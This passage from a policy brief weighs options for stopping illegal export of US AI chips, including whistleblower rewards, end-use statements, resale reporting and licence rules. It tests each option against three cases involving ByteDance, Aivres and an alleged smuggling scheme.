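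Foreigners could claim rewards too. *Issue Brief*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that this matters because most export violations happen abroad. It says an anonymous tip led police in Singapore to arrest three people in 2025 over $390 million worth of AI servers. The bill is modelled on a US programme for reporting securities fraud, which has received tips from more than 130 countries.

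The programme would work less well against shell companies. A reward depends on the government collecting a fine, and a shell company may have no money left by the time agents find it. An employee of a large distributor would therefore have more to gain than an employee of the smuggler. The 60-day deadline would also give BIS more investigations to open but no more money from Congress to conduct them.

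### What a domestic duty could look like

Three further options would deal with domestic sales directly. BIS could probably impose the first two under ECRA, at least in limited form, but the third would need a new statute or emergency order.

**Verified end-use statements.** Before delivering a large order, the seller would collect the name of the buyer's ultimate parent, the address of the data centre, the main users and any plan to export or resell the chips. It would then confirm the most important answers with someone other than the buyer. Congress could also punish false statements made recklessly, since recklessness is easier to prove than intent. The Select Committee has proposed a similar rule for high-risk export licences, under which chief executives would personally certify that their companies did proper due diligence.

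**Reports of sales and resales.** Sellers would send BIS the buyer's name and the chips' serial numbers, and later owners would do the same when they resold the chips. Investigators could then use the serial numbers to trace a server found in Shenzhen to its last declared owner. The system would resemble the Chip Security Act's record of chips abroad, but it would cover sales inside the United States, which the act leaves out.

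Under a licence requirement for sales to US subsidiaries of restricted companies, BIS would review each purchase and could refuse it. Congress would have to choose which companies to cover. If it covered only subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List, the rule would miss RiCloud AI, whose parent BIS does not appear to have listed. Using the headquarters test instead would cover RiCloud, but also hundreds of ordinary Chinese-owned businesses that might never want more than a few servers.

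### Three cases

After a domestic sale, a chip can stay in the United States, leave lawfully or leave illegally. The table applies each option to one known case of each outcome: ByteDance's use of rented chips in US data centres, Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia and the alleged Janford scheme. The results for Aivres are based on the rules in force before November 2026.

| Option | (a) ByteDance rents chips in the United States | (b) Aivres exports servers | (c) Janford allegedly smuggles chips |
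|---|---|---|---|
| Verified end-use statement | The seller may learn that ByteDance is a main user. The sale goes ahead. Prosecutors gain nothing, because there is no crime. | The seller learns who owns Aivres and where the servers are going. The sale goes ahead. Prosecutors gain a signed account of who the servers are for. | The seller learns that there is no data centre, or hears a lie. An honest seller would probably refuse. Prosecutors gain evidence of intent. |
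| Reports of sales and resales | The seller learns little. The sale goes ahead. Prosecutors gain nothing, but officials can count the chips. | The seller learns little. The sale goes ahead. Prosecutors can compare purchases with exports. | The seller learns little. The sale stops only if BIS reacts in time. Prosecutors gain a record of each owner. |
| Location verification, June version | No effect | The seller learns nothing and the sale goes ahead. Prosecutors may find out if a server later moves to China. | The seller learns nothing and the sale goes ahead. Prosecutors gain an extra charge. |
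| Licence for sales to US subsidiaries | No effect if the cloud provider is American-owned | The seller learns who owns Aivres. BIS could stop the sale if Aivres met the ownership test. Prosecutors could charge an unlicensed purchase. | No effect, because Janford had no known Chinese parent |
| Remote Access Security Act | The seller learns nothing and the sale goes ahead, but BIS could restrict the rental. Prosecutors could charge an unlicensed one. | The seller learns nothing and the sale goes ahead. BIS might restrict use by Chinese customers. | No effect |
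| STOP Shells Act | No effect | No effect on the purchase | No effect |
| Whistleblower rewards | No effect without a violation | No effect unless an insider knows of a violation | The seller learns nothing new. An early tip could stop the sale. Prosecutors gain a witness. |

In the ByteDance case, the company buying the chips is an American cloud provider, so checking its ownership would reveal nothing unusual. Asking about the main users would reveal more, though the provider might not have signed its customers yet. Policymakers would benefit, because regular reports could considerably narrow the current estimate of ByteDance's US rentals, whose high end is 20 times its low end. Rogelberg notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, where senators could ask for a better figure.

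The Aivres case shows the limits of asking customers questions. Nvidia already treated Aivres as a top-tier partner and could easily have found its connection to Inspur. Aivres could truthfully have written that its servers were going to Malaysia and Indonesia, and the government was not then enforcing a general licence requirement for those countries. Only a licence requirement for the purchase itself could have stopped the sale, and even that might not have, depending on who owns the other two thirds of Aivres. A signed statement would still have helped show whether Aivres was buying for itself or for Inspur.

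The same statement would be more useful now that exports to Malaysia need a licence, because a distributor that read "Malaysia" on the form would have to ask whether Aivres had one. How useful a domestic check is therefore depends on the export rules for the destination country.

A check would have had the best chance of working in the Janford case, because a property company has no obvious use for supercomputers. But Brian Raymond's company would have done the check, and a dishonest seller can help the buyer fill in the form. Prosecutors allege that Raymond was part of the conspiracy.

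Reports to BIS would partly solve that problem, because Bitworks would have had to name Janford or break the law by leaving it out. To stop the chips from leaving, BIS might want notice several days before each large delivery, but a long wait would raise the same legal doubts as a licence requirement.
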